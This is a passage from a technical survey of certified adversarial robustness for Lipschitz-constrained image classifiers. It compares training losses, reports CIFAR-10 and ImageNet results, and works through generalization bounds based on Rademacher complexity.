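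If the classes overlap, no classifier can be right every time. As τ grows, the limit on τf disappears and the best τf approaches the log-odds of the two classes, whose sign indicates the more probable class. Always predicting that class gives the greatest possible accuracy, but a network trained on limited data may overfit long before it reaches that accuracy.

For a low temperature, we can expand the loss around τ = 0:

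ln(1 + e^(−τyf)) = ln 2 − τyf/2 + τ²f²/8 − …

When τ is small, the term −τyf/2 dominates, and minimizing the average loss amounts to maximizing the average of y f(x). This is the average certified radius, counting the radius of each wrong prediction as negative. The slope is τ/2 for every input, so a confident correct answer has as much influence as a mistake. If the two classes are equally common, the largest possible average is half the Wasserstein distance between them, a measure of how far one class would have to move to coincide with the other. Béthune and colleagues call a function that attains this maximum a Wasserstein classifier.

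Such a classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing. For example, suppose 20 ostriches lie on a line at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 dogs at 3, 7, 11 and so on. A zigzag score with slopes of 1 and −1 classifies all 40 correctly, with an average radius of 0.55. The largest possible average is 1.5, and to reach it the score must rise by 3 from each ostrich to the dog on its right. It can fall by at most 1 before the next ostrich, so it rises overall from left to right. Wherever the boundary is, the score classifies nearly everything to the left as an ostrich and nearly everything to the right as a dog.

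Béthune and colleagues put the best accuracy in this example at 52.5%. They overlook the case where the score falls by 1 between pairs. In that case, a well-placed boundary gets 22 of the 40 right, or 55%. Their conclusion still holds, because the best accuracy approaches 50% as the number of pairs grows.

Real images show the same trade-off in a milder form. Béthune and colleagues trained one network design on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, without altering the training images to create extra examples. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly, then the percentage with a certificate at two 2-norm radii, and the percentage that survived a PGD attack at the same radii:

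| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Attacked, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Attacked, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Raising the temperature τ from 4 to 8 increased accuracy by less than one point and reduced certified accuracy at the smaller radius by 12 points. At the larger radius, certified accuracy ranged from 2% to 30% across temperatures, while accuracy under attack stayed between 35% and 46%. The temperature therefore affected certified accuracy much more than accuracy under this attack. A stronger attack might narrow the difference, since the true robust accuracy at τ = 8 could be anywhere from 2.0% to 38.8%.

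The final temperature seems to matter more than how training reaches it. On Fashion-MNIST, one network started at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, and both finished at τ = 2. They reached 77.5% and 77.2% accuracy on held-out images and gave the same prediction for 93.5% of them. Béthune and colleagues suggest that a single run with a changing temperature could replace a search over many runs.

Temperatures from experiments with different pixel ranges are not directly comparable, because a network with the same Lipschitz constant can produce larger scores when the range is wider. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all distances are 255 times as large, and dividing the temperature by 255 gives the same loss.

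### Hinge margins

The hinge loss with margin m is max(0, m − yf). Its slope has size 1 when yf is below m and is zero otherwise, so an input stops affecting training once its certified radius reaches m. A small m lets the network fit difficult examples. If m is larger than any score the network can produce, the loss is m − yf for every input, and minimizing it gives the Wasserstein classifier again. A large m therefore acts like a low temperature.

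Serrurier and colleagues combined the two objectives in 2021 in the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss:

−yf + α max(0, m − yf)

The loss has a slope of size 1 + α when yf is below m and size 1 when yf is above m. Setting α = 0 gives the Wasserstein classifier, and a very large α gives almost the plain hinge loss. At intermediate values of α, training concentrates on inputs that fall short of the margin, but larger radii for the other inputs still lower the loss.

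Béthune and colleagues varied the loss parameters τ, m and α for one small network on CIFAR-10, and the results formed a frontier along which higher accuracy came with lower certified accuracy. They recommend comparing networks by their whole frontiers, because a difference between two networks tested at one setting each may reflect only their positions on their own frontiers.

However, the losses are not equally efficient at every point. On the random labels, the networks trained with cross-entropy (τ = 256) and HKR (α = 256, m = 36/255) both fitted over 99% of the training images. The cross-entropy network classified 38% of those images correctly with a certificate at 36/255, compared with 91% for the HKR network. Both networks were right on 1% of new images, which is chance level for 100 classes, so a certificate on a training image is not evidence that the network has learned anything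 general.

### Cross-entropy with an offset

The remaining losses refer to the certificate directly. Brau and colleagues describe them as policies for allocating a fixed budget of margin among the inputs. The simplest subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score before the softmax, so that the correct class must win despite a handicap. With u = √2 L ε, it still has the highest score after the subtraction exactly when the input has a certified radius above ε. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* used a version of this idea, and Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, added a temperature:

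ℓ(s, y) = (1/τ) · cross-entropy( softmax( τ(s − u e_y) ), y )

The factor 1/τ keeps the loss's Lipschitz constant at √2 in the 2-norm at every temperature. As τ grows, the loss approaches max(0, u − margin), a hinge loss on the margin.

Prach and Lampert's standard setting is τ = 4 and u = √2, which corresponds to a target certified radius of 1 when L = 1. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, exactly 0.5 at √2, and 0.01 at 2.5. Misclassified inputs therefore have nearly the same influence on training as correctly classified inputs with margins well below the target, while inputs well past the target have almost none.

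They varied the offset for a small network on CIFAR-10, and changed the temperature in inverse proportion. The last five columns are percentages of test images:

| Target radius u/√2 | τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
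| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The best target was always larger than the certification radius. For a radius of 1, a target of 4 worked better than a target of 1. One likely reason is that margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images, so it helps to train for a larger margin. The target of 16 did worse than the target of 4 in every column. Because the offset and the temperature changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

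### GloRo's abstention class

GloRo, the method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), adds an extra class that means "not certified". In the simplest version, its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 L ε. The extra class has the highest score whenever the margin is too small to certify the prediction at radius ε. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the new one, so a low loss requires a prediction that is both correct and certified.

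In the three-class example, the scores are 2, 0.5 and −2, and class 1 is correct. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the extra class gets a score of 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21, which is below 2, so the prediction is certified. The loss is 0.527, compared with 0.216 for plain cross-entropy and 0.399 for cross-entropy with an offset of the same size at τ = 1. With ε = 1.5, the extra class would score 2.62, which is above 2, so the network would abstain.

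GloRo calculates an upper bound on L during training, so the network doesn't need a fixed Lipschitz constant. Scaling up all the scores increases L and the extra score by the same factor, so it can't certify an input that wasn't already certified.

The loss acts mostly on inputs whose radius is near or below the target and, when an input is correctly classified, on its runner-up class. For example, if the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.49, with the same ε, the loss pushes the runner-up's score down about three times as hard as the third class's, although the two are nearly tied. After a small training step, the third class may become the runner-up and get the stronger push.

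Sometimes a classifier doesn't need to separate the closest classes. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) describes a version of GloRo that abstains only if it can't certify a group of top classes against every class outside the group. Two similar dog breeds could then swap ranks without causing an abstention, which leaves more of the margin for keeping both ranked above "ostrich".

### Offsets that depend on the competitor

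EMMA, short for efficient margin maximization, adjusts the scores of all the wrong classes before the cross-entropy and recalculates the adjustments for each input. Brau and colleagues explain that the aim is to demand a large radius against close competitors rather than uniformly against every class. Training therefore focuses on inputs that have a close competitor.

Hu and colleagues trained their LipNeXt networks with EMMA and capped the training radius at 1.5 times the radius they planned to test. A billion-parameter network trained for a radius of 36/255 reached 55.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 40.3% certified accuracy at that radius. The same design trained for a radius of 1 reached 40.2% clean accuracy and 21.1% certified accuracy at radius 1. Hu and colleagues say only that the two networks used different training settings, so the radius may not explain the whole gap.

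Fazlyab and colleagues add to the cross-entropy loss a penalty that shrinks as the certified radius grows. They apply the penalty only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so misclassified inputs are trained with cross-entropy alone. The certified radius is a minimum over all the rival classes, so its gradient normally involves only one of them. They replace the minimum with a smooth lower bound that involves every class, so that several close rivals can influence the same training step.

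### Logit annealing

A loss can reward large margins on correctly classified inputs too much. Certificate regularization, which Singla and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts γ times the margin from the cross-entropy whenever the margin is positive. The reward never levels off, so a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging margins that are already ample. The slope of the loss also jumps at the decision boundary, where the reward starts.

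Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give every input a large margin. Their formal argument treats the reward in certificate regularization as a ramp loss minus 1. This holds only for margins up to 1/γ, beyond which the ramp loss stays at zero while the reward keeps growing. Even so, the total margin is limited, as the earlier example of two pictures a distance of 1 apart showed.

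Their logit-annealing loss starts from Prach and Lampert's offset loss and multiplies it by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. The factor is close to zero for inputs that comfortably exceed the target. We can compare the slopes in the correct class's score for β = 1:

| p | Slope with offset only | Slope with annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
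| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Annealing slightly increases the influence of clear mistakes and cuts the influence of an input at p = 0.99 to about a fiftieth. Training therefore shifts towards inputs that the model misclassifies or only just certifies.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization raised the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, which suggests that much of its gain came from inputs whose radii were already large. Logit annealing raised the variance only to 0.080 and produced a less skewed distribution than either alternative.

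Lai and colleagues also trained several networks with and without the new loss. The table gives the change in percentage points when they used it:

| Network and data | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
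| BRONet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

They designed BRONet themselves. LiResNet comes from the group that introduced EMMA, so the last row probably compares logit annealing with EMMA. Logit annealing helped at every radius on ImageNet, where there are many classes and margins are hard to obtain. On CIFAR-10 it mostly raised accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowered certified accuracy at the largest. Changing the target radius had a much larger effect than any of these changes, raising Prach and Lampert's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 3.3% to 47.9%.

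## How accurate are networks with a guaranteed constant, and what limits them?

The highest published certified accuracies for networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant appear to be those of LipNeXt, the design that combines orthogonal matrices with shifts. Hu and colleagues compare it with two earlier designs, LiResNet and BRONet. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent of test images, with radii in the 2-norm:

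| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
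| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about two thirds of one brightness step. At three times that radius, even the best network certifies only a little over half of the images.

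At similar sizes, LipNeXt is slightly ahead of BRONet. Extra training images from a diffusion model make a larger difference, raising BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points. But these images bring in outside information, because the group that supplied them filtered its generated data with a model trained on 940 million images (Prach and Lampert, 2024, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*).

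On ImageNet, LipNeXt has a clear lead over networks that also trained without generated images:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

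The largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet with generated images, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. The two-billion-parameter network trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the much smaller LiResNet.

### Wider and deeper networks

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks of many shapes on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count in this range added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. On the full set of 1,000 classes, the gain was smaller. Going from one to two billion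 parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255.

The results for depth are less clear. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. But a second comparison, among networks with a billion parameters, lists 28.9% for the same width and 128 layers. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 to 128 layers still helped. The 8-layer network's clean accuracy of 30.7% is also odd, and may be a misprint for 40.7%, since a 32-layer network with as many parameters reached 40.5%. Among the billion-parameter networks, 32 layers worked best, but certified accuracy ranged only from 28.6% to 30.0%.

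All these certificates assume exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certifier that accounts for rounding errors, and doing so lowers certified accuracy. The certifier rejects any network that has a layer whose size times the number format's relative rounding error is at least 1. That error is 1/2,048 in float16, a 16-bit format, so the certifier rejects a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, where the error is 1/256, and its layers have at least 1,024 channels, so it would fail the same test if it also made its predictions in bfloat16. Its certificates therefore require more precise arithmetic than its training does.

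### Which results can we compare?

Adversarial training gives no certificate, so a fair comparison with it has to apply the same attack, at the same radius and in the same norm, to both kinds of network. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, did this for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They ran AutoAttack at a 2-norm radius of 0.5, and computed certificates at 36/255, which is only 0.14:

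| Training | Clean | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified, 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarial | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |
| Constant limited to 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Constant limited to 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Constant limited to 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Constant limited to 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST with an offset | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

LiST adjusts the limit on the Lipschitz constant during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. The offset in the loss then moves the network toward larger margins.

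At nearly equal clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network classified 61.9% of images correctly under attack, and the network with a constant of 32 classified 41.9%. Loose certificates can't explain this gap of 20 points, because the attack doesn't use them. A better design for the constrained network might narrow the gap. Lai and colleagues report 62.6% under AutoAttack for a medium-sized BRONet with 81.1% clean accuracy, but at a radius of 0.42, so that figure doesn't establish whether the gap would narrow.

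Results in different norms are even harder to compare. Brau and colleagues cite 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but that figure is for ∞-norm attacks, so it can't be used to judge whether LipNeXt's 81.7% is better or worse. When Lai and colleagues tested a large BRONet against ∞-norm attacks, it kept 21.0% accuracy at 8/255, well below the 35.3% that SABR, a method designed for this norm, can certify.

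At an ∞-norm radius of 2/255, the same BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the specialized networks, but its guarantee is much weaker. Changing all 3,072 input values by 2/255 gives a 2-norm of 0.435, just beyond 108/255, so BRONet's certified accuracy for such attacks is at most 42.5%. STAPS, another specialized method, certifies 62.7%.

Randomized smoothing results are usually reported at other radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports noise-based certificates for 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and 32.7% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5. A network's certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the ImageNet figure implies at least 32.7% at radius 1. LipNeXt reaches 22.4% at that radius, though the two figures are comparable only if the norm and pixel scale match.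 The CIFAR-10 results cannot be ranked this way, because at LipNeXt's largest radius of 0.42 the smoothed network's certified accuracy could be anywhere from 44.3% to its clean accuracy of 85.4%.

Smoothed certificates also need thousands of runs of the network for each image. Hu and colleagues point out that most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images, which alone leaves a sampling error of up to about three percentage points.

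### How much do loose certificates cost?

An image without a certificate may still be safe. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the medium-sized BRONet at the same 2-norm radii as its certificates, which lets us divide the CIFAR-10 test images into four groups:

| Radius | Wrong without an attack | Attack succeeds | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 69.9 |
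| 72/255 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 55.3 |
| 108/255 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 40.4 |

A perfect certificate could add at most the undecided images to those already certified. At 36/255, this would raise certified accuracy from 69.9% to at most 76.1%. Most of the images without a certificate at this radius are ones the network gets wrong even without an attack. At 108/255, the undecided images are the largest of the three groups without a certificate, so better certificates might help much more there, though some of these images are probably vulnerable to attacks that AutoAttack missed.

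On CIFAR-100, at 36/255, the network was wrong on 45.7% of the clean images, the attack succeeded on another 7.0%, and 7.3% were undecided. With more classes, errors on clean images account for even more of the shortfall.

Certificates can be much looser when training allows a large constant. In the experiments by Chiron and colleagues, the network with a constant of 128 had a certified accuracy of 0.8% at radius 0.14. Its accuracy under attack was 32.8% at radius 0.5, and it must be at least that high at 0.14 because a smaller radius gives the attacker fewer options. So at radius 0.14, at least 32% of images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

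### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that in four image datasets, the distance between classes is much larger than the perturbations researchers normally study. This separation matters because if pictures of dogs and ostriches could lie within 0.1 of each other, no classifier could be both accurate and robust at that radius.

It also proves that a robust classifier exists if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier gives each class a score equal to minus the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r. Moving the input changes its distance to any class by at most the distance moved, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. After a perturbation shorter than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every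 other class, so the correct class keeps the highest score.

Based on the distances that Huster and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a classifier could be robust on 95% of the images at a radius about 16 times the usual 36/255. These measurements can't prove that the classes stay this far apart among all possible images, since a larger dataset would contain closer pairs. But distances shrink very slowly as a dataset grows. Prach and Lampert estimate, from the distances between test images and their nearest training images, that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions. Halving the typical distance would then take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images.

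This slow decrease also makes the ideal scores hard to learn from training images alone. Prach and Lampert calculate that a training set would need at least 10³¹ images before a new image typically had a neighbor at a distance of about 1.

A given network can still have a severe trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one Lipschitz-constrained design with a loss that has an adjustable setting. One value of the setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while another gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. No value gave high accuracy on both measures. This fits the earlier evidence that the training loss is one cause of low accuracy.

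With generated images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reaches almost the same clean accuracy, 92.7%, and certifies 81.7% at the same radius. Any unavoidable trade-off on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 must therefore be small. The evidence is weaker for larger perturbations, which may make some images ambiguous.

### How much depends on the training data?

A robust classifier can exist and still be nearly impossible to learn, even when an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn. Prach and Lampert prove this with a construction that works for a training set of any size. For 50,000 training examples, each input has 23 numbers. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary fixed rule assigns one of two labels based on them. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

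An ordinary classifier can classify every unperturbed input correctly by reading the label from its last number. An attacker can set that number to zero with a tiny perturbation, so a robust classifier has to use the rule that determines the label from the other 22 numbers. Those numbers have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, the classifier does no better than chance, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. But someone who knew the rule could classify every input correctly under any perturbation shorter than 1.

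Images follow more regular rules than this, but CIFAR-10 has something in common with the example. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz-constrained one on selected components. All the figures are percentages, and the certificates are at 36/255:

| Components | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Constrained network, certified on training images | Constrained network, certified on test images |
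|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy from them alone. The constrained network can hardly use them, because a small perturbation can hide the small differences along them. It has to rely on directions with more variance, and a network trained on the first 16 of those memorizes easily but generalizes poorly.

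If robust learning can't rely on these easy signals, it should need more data. Prach and Lampert trained constrained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the dataset added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The gains shrank on MNIST, where accuracy was already high. On CIFAR-100, accuracy barely rose at first because the network learned very little from the smallest subsets. More computation on the same data helped much less than more data did.

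Their fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones after long training. In ordinary image classification, convolutions help a lot because they build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. That assumption seems to do little to reduce the amount of data needed when the classifier also has to be robust.

Generated images raise certified accuracy much less than the rule predicts. BRONet's four million extra images enlarge the training set about 81-fold, or 6.3 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, accuracy should rise by 32 points, but it rose by 7.7. Part of the reason is that certified accuracy was already above 70%, which left less than 30 points to gain. Prach and Lampert also suspect that generated images are less useful than real ones, and they found diminishing gains when they added data without enlarging the network.

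More training data doesn't always improve certified accuracy. When Chiron and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images, LiST raised the constant from 5.2 to 34.7. Clean accuracy rose from 52.5% to 86.9%, and accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 rose from 33.5% to 41.5%. But certified accuracy at radius 36/255 fell from 30.1% to 25.8%, because the larger constant made the certified radii smaller. Prach and Lampert kept the constant fixed, so extra data could increase their networks' certified radii.

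Relying on data alone could take an enormous amount of computation. The adversarially trained network with 74% accuracy under ∞-norm attacks used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to Brau and colleagues, the scaling law fitted in that work predicts that accuracy levels off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

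### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A network might also be too small to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke studied this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They consider n training examples with d numbers each, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1, and a model f with p adjustable parameters. The labels contain random noise that nobody could predict from the inputs. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, which means that it has memorized some of the noise, then with high probability

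Lipschitz constant of f ≥ c √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where c depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits it.

The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is L. When the input dimension d is large, such a function is nearly constant on typical inputs, varying by only about L/√d. This follows from isoperimetry, an assumed property of the input distribution that holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a sphere. Because the function varies so little, the chance that it matches the noise in n labels is extremely small, roughly e^(−nd/L²) apart from constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring constants and logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound L ≳ √(nd/p).

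Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but with p = n the bound is proportional to √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is between the sizes of the two LipNeXt networks trained without generated images. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images at the common size of 224×224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt.

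These numbers are only a rough guide. The number of pixels probably overstates the dimension that matters, and at the estimated 28 dimensions, nd for CIFAR-10 would be only 1.4 million. The theorem also applies only to models that memorize noise, and a classifier could avoid fitting mislabeled images. Finally, the theorem gives a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with enough parameters may still be far from smooth.

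Experiments suggest that network size isn't the main obstacle on the original CIFAR-10 training set. Prach and Lampert trained a constrained network for 3,000 passes without altering the images, and it reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1. Its certified accuracy was far lower on test images at every radius. The network was large enough to fit 50,000 images robustly, but it may not be large enough to fit the whole distribution, even with far more data.

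LipNeXt's results support the view that network size and training data have to increase together. Without generated images, quadrupling its size to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the size again raised accuracy at every radius, by 2.5 points at 36/255 and 0.9 at 108/255.

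## Do the bounds carry over to unseen data and to a shifted distribution?

Training selects a network for its low loss on the training images, so its average loss on those images is usually lower than its risk. Nern and colleagues avoid this problem in their Theorem 1 with inputs that were not used in training. A bound computed from the training images has to hold for every predictor that training could have selected, so its size depends on how varied those predictors are.

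### Rademacher complexity and the contraction lemma

The usual measure of this variety is how well the predictors can match random noise. Give each of the n training inputs a sign σᵢ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For a class F of predictors with a single score, the (empirical) Rademacher complexity is

R̂(F) = (1/n) E[ max over f in F of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where the expectation is over the random signs. A class with only one predictor has a complexity of 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of 1 and −1 on the n inputs has a complexity of at least 1.

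Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, use a standard bound of the following form. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − ρ every predictor in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ average training loss + 2 R̂(ℓ∘F) + 3 √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

Here ℓ∘F is the class of losses that the predictors produce, and its complexity is awkward to compute directly. The contraction lemma, usually credited to Michel Talagrand, replaces it with the complexity of the scores. If the loss has constant C, then

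R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ C · R̂(F)

The proof changes one input at a time. Fix all the signs except the last. Let A(f) be the sum of the other terms, and let φ be the loss on the last input as a function of its score. Averaging over the last sign gives

½ max over f, f′ of [ A(f) + A(f′) + φ(f(xₙ)) − φ(f′(xₙ)) ]

The last two terms differ by at most C |f(xₙ) − f′(xₙ)|. We can drop the absolute value because swapping f and f′ reverses the sign of the difference and leaves A(f) + A(f′) unchanged. This gives the average, over the last sign σₙ, of the maximum of A(f) + σₙ C f(xₙ), with the loss on the last input replaced by C times its score. Repeating the step for the other inputs completes the proof. The labels can differ because each input has its own φ.

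The lemma covers only a single score. In 2016, Andreas Maurer proved a version for K scores that uses the loss constant in the 2-norm. It has an extra factor of √2 and uses a separate random sign for each class on each input.

### Margin bounds

For a classifier with one score and labels y = ±1, the margin is y f(x). The ramp loss has a constant of 1/γ and is never lower than the zero-one loss, so the lemma gives

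error rate ≤ share of training inputs with margin ≤ γ + (2/γ) R̂(F) + 3 √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

For linear heads on a frozen encoder, the complexity R̂(F) is at most BG/√n if the weight vector has length at most B and every representation has length at most G. For given signs σᵢ, the maximizing weight vector points along Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ), and the maximum is B times the length of that sum. The average length over random signs is at most G√n, and dividing by n gives the bound.

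With B = 2, G = 10, γ = 2 and 10,000 training inputs, the complexity term is 0.20 and the last term is 0.04 at ρ = 0.05. The error rate on new inputs is then at most 24 percentage points above the share of training inputs with a margin of 2 or less. This bound is loose but informative. It requires an encoder trained on other data, because otherwise F would have to include every encoder that training could have produced.

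For a whole ReLU network, the best-known bound of this type comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017). Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the row lengths of its weight matrix after subtracting a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero. If R is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, the complexity term is, up to constants and logarithms,

(R / (γ√n)) · (Π sᵢ) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

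The product of spectral norms is the same upper limit on the Lipschitz constant as before. Dividing it by γ makes the bound independent of the scale of the scores, since doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the product and the margins.

For large networks the complexity term is far above 1, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. In a network with ten orthogonal layers of width 1,024, every sᵢ is 1. With zero as the reference, each row has length 1, so bᵢ is 1,024 and the last factor is about 32,000. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 28 if a typical pixel value is 0.5. With 50,000 images and a generous margin of 0.5, the complexity term is about 8,000. The bound is therefore useless even for a network with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1, and for an ordinary network the product of norms makes the term far larger.

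Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that bounds of this kind can grow with the training set size n, even while the test error falls, because the weight norms grow faster than √n. The ratio of margin to norms is more useful for comparing networks. Bartlett and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels had much smaller margins relative to their norms than networks trained on the true labels.

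### What an attacker adds

The contraction lemma doesn't apply directly to the adversarial loss. That loss depends on the scores at every point an attacker can reach, while the lemma needs a function of the score at xᵢ alone. For a linear classifier with score θ · x + b, Khim and Loh solve this by writing out the worst case. An attacker with budget ε can lower y f(x) by exactly ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. If the loss falls as y f(x) rises, the adversarial loss is the ordinary loss of the score

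θ · x + b − yε‖θ‖_q

and the lemma applies to this new score. If ‖θ‖₂ is at most M₂, ‖θ‖_q is at most M_q and no input is longer than R, Khim and Loh bound the complexity by

M₂R/√n + εM_q/(2√n)

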